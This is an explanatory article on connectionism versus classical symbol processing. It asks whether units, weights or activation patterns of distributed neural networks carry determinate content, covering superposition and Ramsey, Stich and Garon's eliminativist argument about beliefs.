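# Can parts of a distributed neural network carry determinate content? The debate and the contrast with classical symbol processors

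## What are the two kinds of system, and what is it for a part to carry content?

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple computing elements joined by connections of different strengths. Connectionism is the research programme in cognitive science that uses such networks as models of the mind. Its older rival, the classical or symbolic approach, likens thinking to the work of an ordinary digital computer, which applies rules to strings of symbols. Since the 1980s philosophers have argued over a difference in how the two kinds of system store information. A classical computer stores each item in its own place. In many trained networks, each item is spread over many elements and each element serves many items, so it is unclear whether any part of the network stands for something definite or whether only the whole does. Small networks first prompted this question, but it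 also applies to the large language models of the 2020s, which consist of the same sort of elements in far greater numbers.

### A network

The elements are called units. At any moment a unit holds a single number, its activation (Hinton (1989) uses the terms "state" and "activity level" for the same thing). Each connection from one unit to another has a strength, its weight. A positive weight means that activity in the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the receiving unit down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the influence of one unit on another is typically the sender's activation times the weight, so that an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up all the influences that reach it, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and puts the sum through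 an activation function f:

aᵤ = f(Σᵢ wᵢᵤ aᵢ + bᵤ)

Here aᵤ is the activation of the receiving unit u, aᵢ the activation of a sending unit i, wᵢᵤ the weight between them, and bᵤ the bias. The function f can be a step function. With a threshold of 0.65, a sum of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a sum of 0.2 gives 0. Networks that learn usually use a smoother function, such as an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, because training depends on how much a small change in a weight would change the output.

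Units usually come in layers. Input units receive the problem, output units hold the answer, and the units in between are called hidden units. In a feed-forward network, the simplest arrangement, activation runs only from input to output.

A network learns its weights through training, usually by backpropagation. The weights start at random values. The procedure gives the network an example, compares its output with the correct one, and works backwards from the output layer to estimate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After many rounds, the network may get every example right, and often new ones as well. The trainer has specified the inputs and the correct outputs, but not what any hidden unit should do, so we have to investigate what a hidden unit stands for, if it stands for anything.

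An activation pattern is the list of activations of a group of units at one moment, which can be treated as a vector. The group's activation space is the space of all the patterns it could take, with one dimension per unit. A group of four units therefore has a four-dimensional activation space, and each of its patterns is a point in that space.

### A classical serial machine

Most ordinary computers use a design that goes back to von Neumann (1945). His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* divided the machine into an arithmetical part, a central control that puts operations in their proper sequence, a memory, and units for input and output. A year later, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann pointed out in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that one memory can hold both the numbers and the orders that govern the calculation, provided that the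 orders are in numerical code and the machine can distinguish them from the numbers. The control then carries out the orders. The memory consists of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address.

The machine is serial, meaning that it takes one step after another. Von Neumann proposed that it should never do two things at once if this would noticeably add to the number of its elements. More equipment would make a vacuum-tube machine slower and less reliable, and the tubes were already so fast that he saw no need for parallel operation. These reasons concern engineering rather than symbols, and a machine that processed symbols in parallel would be no less classical.

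The machine is classical because of how it treats the contents of its cells. In *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry*, Newell and Simon define symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of larger structures, which they call expressions. A program applies rules to expressions according to their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that takes any sentence of the form "p and q" and returns p. From "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" it produces "Fred likes broccoli", and it would work the same way on a sentence of that form about any other subject.

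### Where each machine keeps "dogs have fur"

A classical machine can judge "Dogs have fur" true or false simply by searching a stored list of true sentences. Address 200 holds the code for "dogs", 201 the code for "have" and 202 the code for "fur", and the next sentence begins at 203. The program compares the symbol at 200 with the first symbol of the question. If they match, it goes on to 201, and if not, it jumps to the next sentence. It outputs "true" if all three symbols match, and "false" if it reaches the end of the list without finding the sentence. The information that dogs have fur is stored at addresses 200 to 202, and erasing those three cells would make the machine get this sentence wrong and no other.

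Real computers do not always store an item in one place. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a word processor that scatters the parts of a sentence over distant addresses with links between them. Someone reading through the memory might be unable to say where a given sentence was, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. So the classical machine is distinctive because its items are functionally discrete, meaning that one can add, remove or use each independently of the others, and not because each has a neat location.

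Despite its name, a semantic network belongs with the classical machine for present purposes. It is an older kind of psychological model, a diagram of labelled nodes and links in which every proposition has its own node. Deleting one node therefore removes one proposition, just as on the list.

Ramsey and colleagues also trained a connectionist network to classify sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. The network has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". Each sentence is encoded as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They stopped training when the output was reliably above 0.9 for the true sentences and below 0.1 for the false ones.

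If every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, this network has 68 weights and 5 biases, and those 73 numbers hold everything it has learned. When the input is "Dogs have fur", eight input units are at 1 and eight at 0, so each hidden unit adds eight of its weights to its bias, and its other eight input weights contribute nothing. When the input is "Cats have fur", six of those eight weights are used again. A search for the weights that hold the fact about dogs will therefore turn up weights that are also used for the fact about cats. Ramsey and colleagues concluded from this sort of overlap that no distinct part of the network represents any single sentence.

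### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, which represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. In a photograph of a dog, the vehicle is the inked paper and the content is the dog. In the classical machine, the vehicle is the string of codes at addresses 200 to 202, and the content is that dogs have fur. For the network, the candidate vehicles are a single unit, a pattern over several units, a weight or set of weights, a direction in activation space, and the whole network. Much of the later disagreement is about which of these, if any, has content.

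Vehicles can have properties that their contents lack. In the code that Ramsey and colleagues chose, the digits for fur (00001111) have 1s in exactly the places where the digits for fins (00001100) or gills (00000011) have them. This overlap is only in the vehicles and doesn't mean that fur consists of fins and gills, although it may well affect how easily the network learns.

It is much harder to explain what gives a vehicle its content, and the classical machine does not settle the question. Newell and Simon tie content to use. On their account, an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The machine with the list hardly meets even that condition, since it never interacts with dogs. A sentence in it may get its meaning from the meanings of its words and their order, but something else must fix the meanings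 of the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* treats this as a standing puzzle for symbolic schemes.

People supply the meanings in both toy machines. If "wolves" replaces "dogs" throughout, both machines run as before and all sixteen sentences keep their truth values. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, make the more general point that a network can be seen as performing a cognitive task only if somebody interprets its initial activations as a problem and its final ones as a solution. The classical machine's advantage is therefore only that it has separate items to which people can assign contents.

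### Active and standing states

Ramsey and colleagues distinguish information that a system merely has from information that it is using. For example, most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but few of them were thinking about it this morning. The two kinds of system handle this difference in different ways.

In a classical machine, the standing item and the active item are the same string, which is stored in memory and copied to the processor when the program calls for it. In a network, the standing state and the active state are different kinds of thing. The standing state consists of the weights and biases, which are set by training and stay fixed while the network runs. The active state is the activation pattern, which changes with the input. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of the small network take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, presumably in hundredths,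 and the next sentence replaces those values with others. A group of units can have only one pattern at a time, so a network cannot keep all its knowledge as patterns. Nor are individual patterns stored in the weights for later use.

The question "Which part stands for the fact that dogs have fur?" is therefore ambiguous when the system is a network. It could be about the pattern that occurs while the network processes the sentence, and there is plainly such a pattern. It could also be about whatever in the 73 numbers stores the fact the rest of the time, and that answer is much less clear. An argument that works for patterns may not work for weights, and much of the misunderstanding in the literature comes from this.

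### Isolation, content and determinacy

Three further questions are easy to confuse, but a single unit of the small network is enough to show how they differ. The seventh input unit is 1 for every sentence about dogs and 0 for every sentence about cats or fish.

Can one isolate this part? Certainly. One can read its value, set it to 0 and see what happens to the output.

The unit's link with dogs does not establish that the unit has content. Ramsey and colleagues assigned a meaning to the block of eight digits and none to the seventh digit alone, so the link is a by-product of the code. In any case, a regular link is not obviously enough for content. A laptop's fan speeds up whenever the machine plays a video, and nobody takes the fan's speed to represent videos.

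Suppose the unit does have content. That content is determinate if it is one thing and not another. It could be "dog", but it could equally be "neither cat nor fish", since both apply to the same sentences on this list. A larger list might distinguish these two, but it would fail to distinguish other pairs, such as "dog" and "dog-shaped thing". If the content is determinate, something must make one candidate the correct one, perhaps the history of training, what the rest of the network does with the signal, or the unit's connections to the outside world.

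The answers can combine in almost any way. Each of the 68 weights is easy to isolate, but perhaps none of them means anything. The whole network has some claim to content even if its parts have none, and Ramsey and colleagues themselves describe such networks as encoding a set of propositions "collectively or holistically". The classical machine's code for "dogs" is easy to isolate, but it might just as well mean wolves. So proving that a network can't be divided into separate items would not settle whether its patterns have content. Finding a unit that can be switched off with the loss of exactly one ability would not by itself show what the unit had represented.

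### How the dispute arose

Both kinds of machine draw on work from 1943, when Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, showed that networks of all-or-none units can carry out logical calculations. Von Neumann used their simplified neurons when he described the elements of his computer. Networks that learned attracted much interest around 1960, but lost it and much of their funding after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network without hidden units cannot compute even "one or the other but not both". Backpropagation removed that obstacle in 1986. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes of network models of psychological processes, appeared the same year. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, it sold out its first printing before publication and sold 30,000 copies within a year. In its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed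 Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked what makes people smarter than machines, and named "software" as the classic answer from artificial intelligence.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical architecture, in which each state of affairs the system can represent has its own symbolic expression. Paul Smolensky, who had worked on the new models, argued in the same year that networks work below the level of symbols, and that when a network misrepresents the world, generally no particular state is responsible. Ramsey, Stich and Garon built on this in 1990, arguing that if networks of this sort are the right account of human memory, beliefs in the ordinary sense do not exist. They thought it too early to tell whether such networks are the right account.

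## How do localist and distributed representations differ?

A localist representation gives each item its own unit or small group of units. For a vocabulary of six symbols ("mouse", "cat", "a", "catches" and the two brackets), a localist code needs six units, and each symbol switches on one of them. "Mouse" is 1 0 0 0 0 0 and "cat" is 0 1 0 0 0 0. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, contrast this with a distributed code of three units, which hold the numbers of vowels, consonants and other characters in the symbol. In this code "mouse" is 3 2 0. No unit is reserved for "mouse", and the vowel unit is used in the code for every word.

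*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, gives the classic definition of a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many items. This definition does not distinguish several properties that can occur separately. A code may spread an item over many units, build it from component features, or superpose several items on the same units or weights. Superposition is the main reason to doubt that a part of a network stands for anything definite.

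### Spreading and microfeatures

Suppose that ten units switch on together whenever a network is shown a dog, and at no other time. The representation extends over ten units and would survive the loss of one, but each unit stands for dogs as much as a single dog unit would. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder called such representations "extended" in 1991 and argued that a definition of distribution needs something stronger. Classical theories have extended representations too. For example, defenders of mental imagery hold that an image extends over many neurons.

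In the distributed scheme of Hinton and colleagues, each active unit stands for a microfeature, a small property that many items can share, and a combination of microfeatures represents an item. The pattern for chimpanzees has one part shared with all other apes and another part specific to chimpanzees. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the active units change, including those from the shared ape units, so the network generalises the fact to gorillas. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, further changes remove the link between onions and the shared ape pattern but keep the link to the units specific to chimpanzees. A localist network with one unit per species would need an extra mechanism to generalise like this, such as activation that spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar species.

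No unit in this scheme stands for chimpanzees, but each may still stand for a definite feature. Representing items by their features therefore changes the content of the units rather than removing it.

The features must be sufficient for the task. Ferrone and Zanzotto's three-unit code represents both brackets as 0 0 1, so nothing later in the network could tell them apart. Hinton and colleagues give a subtler case, in which the first letter of a string is w or l, the second is i or e, and the third is g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" count as words. With one unit for each letter, every string has its own pattern, but a single output unit cannot pick out the two words, whatever its weights. Among the strings that end in g, each of the letters w, l, i and e occurs once in a word and once in a non-word, so none of these letters on its own helps to identify the words. Units for the pairs "wi" and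 "le" solve the problem. The code is still distributed, because the "wi" unit is also on for "wif".

### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues also gave an argument from efficiency. In their example, a network represents the position of a dot on a plane using units that are either on or off. A localist code divides the plane into small zones that do not overlap and assigns one unit to each. Accuracy is the number of different codes that occur as the dot moves a standard distance in a straight line. A hundred units make a ten-by-ten grid, so the dot passes through ten zones as it crosses the plane. In k dimensions, accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units. The position and orientation of an edge in three-dimensional space take six dimensions, so a million units would give only ten steps along each.

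Coarse coding uses large, overlapping zones. Let n units have circular zones of radius r, with centres scattered at random. The code now changes whenever the dot crosses the boundary of any circle. A straight path cuts every circle whose centre lies within a distance r of it, and the number of such centres is proportional both to n and to the width of that strip. In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section grows as r to the power k − 1, so that

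accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy on a plane and multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32 in six dimensions. Although each active unit then narrows down the position less, the overlap of all the active zones narrows it down more.

Coarse coding works less well when several dots are present, because a unit responds the same way to two dots inside its circular zone as to one. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe this as a loss of resolution, meaning how close two points can be while the code still distinguishes them. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that a zone should be about as wide as the distance between things that are present together. Coarse coding also suits only tasks in which neighbouring positions call for similar responses, because neighbours activate nearly the same units.

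Coarse coding alone does not make content indeterminate. A unit that turns on for a dot anywhere in a certain circle has broad but determinate content.

### Superposition as the essence of distribution

In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder observed that researchers claimed to find distributed representations in many different places and described them in equally different ways. He proposed that they share "semantic superposition", in which several contents occupy the same space and a single point in the space of representations represents all of them at once. As LibreTexts reports, his 1991 paper counts two items as superposed if the same resources represent both. These resources may be units, when different patterns use the same group, or weights, when one set holds many associations. The ten dog units don't meet this criterion, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon's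 network does, since the same weights serve the facts about dogs and the facts about cats.

Hinton and colleagues trained a network that illustrates the effects of superposition in the weights. It has 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning, and it learned to connect 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. After long training it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words but did not make it lose any single word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

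Hinton and colleagues then added noise to the weights, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network on only some of the words. Performance on the omitted words also improved, although they were unrelated to the retrained ones. Every weight helps store every word, so retraining on some words removes noise that had affected all the words. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover like this, and Hinton and colleagues call the effect a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations.

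Van Gelder concluded from his definition that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones. But superposition in his sense also occurs in older symbolic models. A semantic network may define each concept by a set of features, so that one feature node takes part in many concepts. Van Gelder later conceded, in *Distributed vs. local representation*, that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources at all. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, however, because the feature node has a single content of its own, such as "has wings", and only the concepts built from it overlap.

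### Composition and superposition

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Distributed Representations* (2023) that the term "distributed representation" covers two strategies, composition and superposition. He illustrated them with an example from Thorpe (1989), in which four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. A localist code needs sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a green square by switching on two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns.

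On the question of whether parts carry content, the compositional code is closer to the localist code than to the dense one. Every unit in the compositional code has a content, and a later unit can respond to green things through one connection. In the dense code, each unit is on for half of the items, which are an arbitrary mixture of colours and shapes, and a later unit generally cannot pick out the green ones by adding up weighted inputs.

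There is also a trade-off between composition and superposition. If features can occur in any combination, n features need 2ⁿ different patterns, so four binary units can represent only four features. If just one item occurs at a time, the same four units can represent sixteen items. Composition provides the ability to generalise and superposition saves units, so a distributed code with both advantages is a compromise. Such a compromise is possible when most combinations of features never occur. Green might then be represented by the joint activity of units A and B, and square by that of D and E, while each unit also helps to represent other colours or shapes.

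Composition raises a separate problem, because a network that represents a red circle and a blue square at once needs a way to bind each colour to its shape.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example makes the cost of superposition exact. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two units. Give each feature a vector of length 1 in the two-dimensional activation space, with 120 degrees between any two:

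A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation pattern is the sum of the vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the pattern with that feature's vector (multiply the matching entries and add the results). Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If the strengths are a, b and c, the reading for A is therefore

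a − ½(b + c)

and the other two readings follow the same rule. A threshold at zero then turns any negative reading into 0.

| Active features | Readings of A, B, C | After the threshold | Three localist units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, with B at half strength | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

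When one feature is active, the threshold removes all the interference. When two are active at full strength, the output shows the correct two at half their strength. A weak feature active alongside a strong one is lost. When all three are active at full strength, their vectors cancel out, and the pattern is the same as when none is active. Three localist units would represent every combination correctly at every strength, but that is one more unit than the distributed representation uses.

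Networks arrive at such arrangements through training. Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Their small networks had to pass five features through two dimensions and reconstruct them on the other side. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives the formula, in which x is the list of feature strengths and x̂ its reconstruction:

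x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature vectors, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is the list of biases, and ReLU is the threshold at zero. The three-vector example uses this formula with b = 0. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. Without the threshold, it never represented more than two, however sparse the features were.

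So a network can superpose items and still separate them, provided that few are active at once. Hinton and colleagues had found a similar dependence in 1986. They imagined intermediate units that each respond to a set of w words and excite every feature of meaning that any word in the set has. A word activates u of these units, and a feature switches on only if all u excite it. If a proportion p of words have a given feature, the chance that it switches on wrongly is

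f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With u = 10 and w = 20, this chance is 86% if 20% of words have the feature, but about 1 in 40 million if 1% do. The intermediate units are equally unspecific in both cases.

### Degrees, and what the code is a code of

Superposition comes in degrees, as van Gelder recognised. Two items may share all their units or only some of them, and a unit may help represent a few items or many. Superposition also limits how much a network can store. In a Hopfield network, a memory in which every stored pattern uses the same connections, N units can hold only about 0.18N distinct patterns, or about 18 for a hundred units, according to a result cited in LibreTexts.

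*Toy Models of Superposition* measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. For vectors of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared dot products with all the features, including itself. In the example, each of the three features has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. A feature at right angles to all others has a whole dimension, as in a localist code.

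Whether a code is localist also depends on what it is supposed to represent. A unit for the letter K is localist with respect to letters, but a word represented by three active letter units is distributed over them. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, the psychologist Mike Page (2017) defines a model as localist with respect to a type of entity, such as words, if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. Once the type is fixed, Page regards "semi-localist" as no more meaningful than "semi-pregnant". His definition still allows degrees of superposition, because it requires only that each item have such a unit and does not limit how much else the unit does. The classification can also change with scale. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for mental images and for sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each,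 which makes their scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Selective units

In 1969 Charles Gross and his colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's brain that responded selectively to images of hands. Gross later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell". Many similar findings followed and encouraged psychologists who wanted single units in their models to represent words or faces. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued for localist models in general, and insisted that they can also contain distributed representations.

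Some brain recordings seemed to contradict Page. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-responsive cells in monkeys and found that the number of faces that could be distinguished from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of cells. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page replied that a localist cell also responds, less than maximally, to faces that resemble its own. A cell for his great-aunt would respond more to a picture of his grandmother than to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so it would help to tell those two apart although it stands for neither. In his simulations, a localist network produced the same pattern of results. His reply convincingly shows that the recordings are compatible with either kind of code, but it is not evidence that the monkeys' code was localist.

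Plaut and McClelland (2000) raised a different objection, about method, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*. They argued that researchers should let a network learn and then see what its units do, rather than assign meanings to the units in advance. They doubted that anyone could decide in a principled way which items should have their own unit, such as whether a misspelt word needs a new one. They expected learning to produce dense, overlapping codes where similar inputs call for similar outputs, and sparser, more localist-looking codes where they do not, with a continuum in between.

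Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. Each word had three letters, with one input unit per letter in each position, which allowed 1,000 possible words. They varied the vocabulary size (30 or 300 words) and whether the network learned words in lists or one at a time. They measured a hidden unit's selectivity for a letter as the smallest gap in activation between any word with the letter and any word without it, so a perfect detector scores 1.

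Selective units appeared in only one of the four conditions, when the network learned lists from the large vocabulary. In that condition, 14 of the 30 letters had a unit that scored above 0.5. The network could also repeat lists of new words, whereas the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary almost completely failed to. Bowers and colleagues explain this by the "superposition catastrophe", in which several distributed patterns active together produce an ambiguous blend. On their account, a network with a small vocabulary can cope with the ambiguity by producing the most likely familiar words, which makes it fail on new ones, but this no longer works with a large vocabulary, where separate units avoid the ambiguity. Their earlier paper, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), had found that the number of localist units grows with the amount of superposition.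 A University of Bristol news release gives the example that if RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY each have a unit, all three can be active without confusion.

This result supports Page's conclusion and Plaut and McClelland's method, but it fits their prediction less well, because repeating a word calls for similar outputs from similar inputs, and the deciding factor was the need to keep several items active together. However, the networks in the 2015 paper that developed letter units all received their letters in localist form, so training had to preserve or rebuild a division that the experimenters had supplied. That division was not enough to produce selective units, since none developed from the same inputs when words came one at a time.

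Selectivity is also an uncertain guide to what a unit does. Bowers and colleagues removed the selective units one by one. On average, the network then failed on 25% of the words that contained the unit's letter and on almost none of the others. But removing one unit for the letter i made the network fail on every word with an i, while removing another, which had a selectivity of 0.99, made it fail on none of them. The only unit selective for x was also dispensable, perhaps because the network had a distributed code for x as well. LibreTexts describes a smaller experiment with a clearer outcome, in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem. Removing a unit caused more severe and more specific damage the more local its function was.

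### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Most hidden units are not letter detectors. When Bowers and colleagues trained their network on words one at a time, they found no interpretable pattern in the responses of any of its 200 hidden units. Bau similarly observes that in neural networks generally, some units seem to encode a specific concept, but many others match no concept that people can identify. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

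Superposition is one cause of polysemantic units. In the three-vector example, the first unit goes up for A and down for B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C, so neither responds to only one feature. But polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. If two features lie in two dimensions at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both units respond to both features, although the vectors are at right angles and each feature can be read back without interference. Olah treats this as a trivial kind of distribution because rotating the axes would turn it into a localist code. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including features that the network represents nonlinearly. A mixed response in a single unit therefore shows only that the unit is the wrong place to look for a feature, and methods exist for finding features in directions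 that span multiple units.

A unit can respond in a regular way and still have unclear content. In the network of Bowers and colleagues, four units were each active for every word except those containing a particular letter. The unit that was off for words with a v could represent v by being off or "anything but v" by being on, and its activations would be the same in both cases. The two readings predict different effects from removing the unit. When Bowers and colleagues removed it, the network failed on 97% of the words without a v and on none of the words with one, which favours "anything but v". Removing two of the other units, which were off for words with an i and words with a u respectively, had almost no effect on words with or without the letter.

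## Why has it been argued that no part of a distributed network stores a single belief?

The best-known argument about networks and belief rests on superposition in the weights. If the same weights serve many facts, it seems no part of the network stores one fact and nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like a network of this kind, people have no beliefs. This is a form of eliminativism, the claim that some supposed kind of thing does not exist, as chemists came to think of phlogiston. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's work, Stich had already suggested that such models would have radical consequences for folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

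The argument's first premise is that people ordinarily take beliefs to be separate inner states, each with its own content and effects. Its second premise is that certain networks contain no such states. Concluding that beliefs do not exist takes a further step, because people might have beliefs and merely be mistaken about what they are like. Critics have attacked both premises and the further step.

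### What people assume about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues use "propositional modularity", a term from Stich's earlier work, for the common-sense premise that beliefs are functionally discrete, have content, and cause other beliefs and behaviour because of that content.

Their evidence for discreteness is that people find it natural to say that someone has gained or lost a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have acquired that belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators, but given that background he can gain or lose it on its own. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, broadly accepts the claim but thinks it slightly too strong. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone, so beliefs come and go in small clusters.

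Content matters here because everyday generalisations refer to it. For instance, people who think that mountain snow delays the train will usually expect a delay when they hear that it has snowed. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if it is suitable for such law-like generalisations. "Believes that the train will be late" is projectable in everyday psychology. It is also projectable in older theories of memory, which predict, for example, that people who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will remember this with a certain probability.

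The argument depends mostly on the claim about causes. In one example, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could have brought her there. People assume that there is a fact about which desire did, even if the other would have been enough.

In the parallel example for beliefs, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People assume that there is typically a definite answer about which beliefs he used, and that a belief he has held for years may have played no part in this inference. A system that has beliefs in the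 ordinary sense must therefore be able to hold two at once and use only one of them.

Most psychological models before connectionism easily meet this requirement. In a semantic network, for instance, a search for an answer may end without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Which networks the argument is about

Ramsey and colleagues' argument covers only networks that meet three conditions. In some other networks, individual units stand for features, and a strongly positive connection from one unit to another could count as the belief that things with the first feature also have the second.

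The network must encode information so widely across its weights and biases that one cannot isolate the representation of a particular proposition in any unit, weight or bias.

The network's hidden units must also have no comfortable interpretation as symbols. Ramsey and colleagues call such units "subsymbolic", a term they take from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Smolensky, however, held that the numerical variables in his models correspond to features too fine-grained for the concepts that people consciously use. A network could therefore be subsymbolic in his sense and still have meaningful parts throughout, although those parts would not be beliefs.

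Finally, the modeller must offer the network as a theory of cognition that competes with other theories of memory. If the network only shows how neurons carry out a classical program, the beliefs may be in the program. Smolensky compared connectionist and traditional models to quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues prefer a comparison with theories of heat. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and once they explained it by the motion of molecules instead, they concluded that caloric does not exist.

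The conclusion is conditional on such networks being the right account of human memory, which Ramsey and colleagues leave open. They expected some readers to argue in reverse that beliefs obviously exist, so connectionism is false. Other objections concern whether their small network is realistic. Daniel Dennett and others had doubted that such models would scale up to thousands of propositions, and critics pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, without massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so they "win by default". That is correct as logic, but a conditional that is true only for that reason would provide no information about belief.

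### Sixteen sentences and one more

Their Network A, the small network described earlier, learned to classify sentences about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. The three animals and seven attributes allow 21 sentences, of which sixteen were used in training. Ramsey and colleagues report the network's answers to two of the other five, and both were correct. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. The training set did include "Dogs have legs".

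Because the same weights encode many propositions, Ramsey, Stich and Garon conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a particular answer. Yet people do ask whether a particular belief led Inspector Clouseau to his conclusion.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs", with the code 11110000 11001000. In a semantic network, one could point to the extra node for this belief. The differences between Networks A and B are "many and widespread", and Ramsey and colleagues found nothing among them that corresponds to the added belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks because training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably also differ throughout. Ramsey and colleagues do not report such a pair, so their comparison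 does not show how much of the difference is due to the added sentence.

Their published codes also make "Fish have eggs" a poor example of distributed storage. The code for eggs begins with two 1s, while the codes for the other seven attributes begin with two 0s. In Network B, two input units are therefore on for "Fish have eggs" and off for all the other sentences. If each input unit connects to each hidden unit, eight weights lead out of those two units, and changing them cannot affect the other sixteen answers. An experimenter could make Network B judge "Fish have eggs" false by choosing values for these weights that give it the same hidden pattern as "Fish have fleas". However, the same eight weights would also affect the network's answer to "Dogs have eggs", so they seem to carry something about eggs in general. None of the original sixteen sentences has weights to itself in this way,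 because every input unit that is on for one of them is also on for at least four others.

The attributes in those sixteen sentences have codes containing two, four or six 1s. For dogs and cats, the sentence is true if the code has four or more 1s and false if it has two. For fish, it is the other way round. This single rule gives the right answer for all sixteen sentences and both of the untrained ones. It also works for "Fish have eggs", whose attribute has three 1s, if the cutoff is between three and four. A classical program could apply the rule in a line or two by counting the 1s and checking whether the animal is a fish, and it would also have no separate item for "Dogs have fur". The outputs don't show whether Network A follows the rule. But since it could have learned one regularity instead of sixteen facts, its lack of sixteen separate items may be due as much to the task as to the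 way networks store information.

### Hidden codes, patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues discuss three suggestions about where the separate beliefs might be after all. Each of them attacks the network premise.

A critic might suggest that the network has a discrete code that nobody has noticed. When an ordinary computer scatters sentences across its memory, they are also hard to see, yet one can still erase a single sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no argument that comes close to showing that such a code is impossible, and that its discovery would leave their argument "seriously undermined". They reply only that the critic should give some reason to think the code exists.

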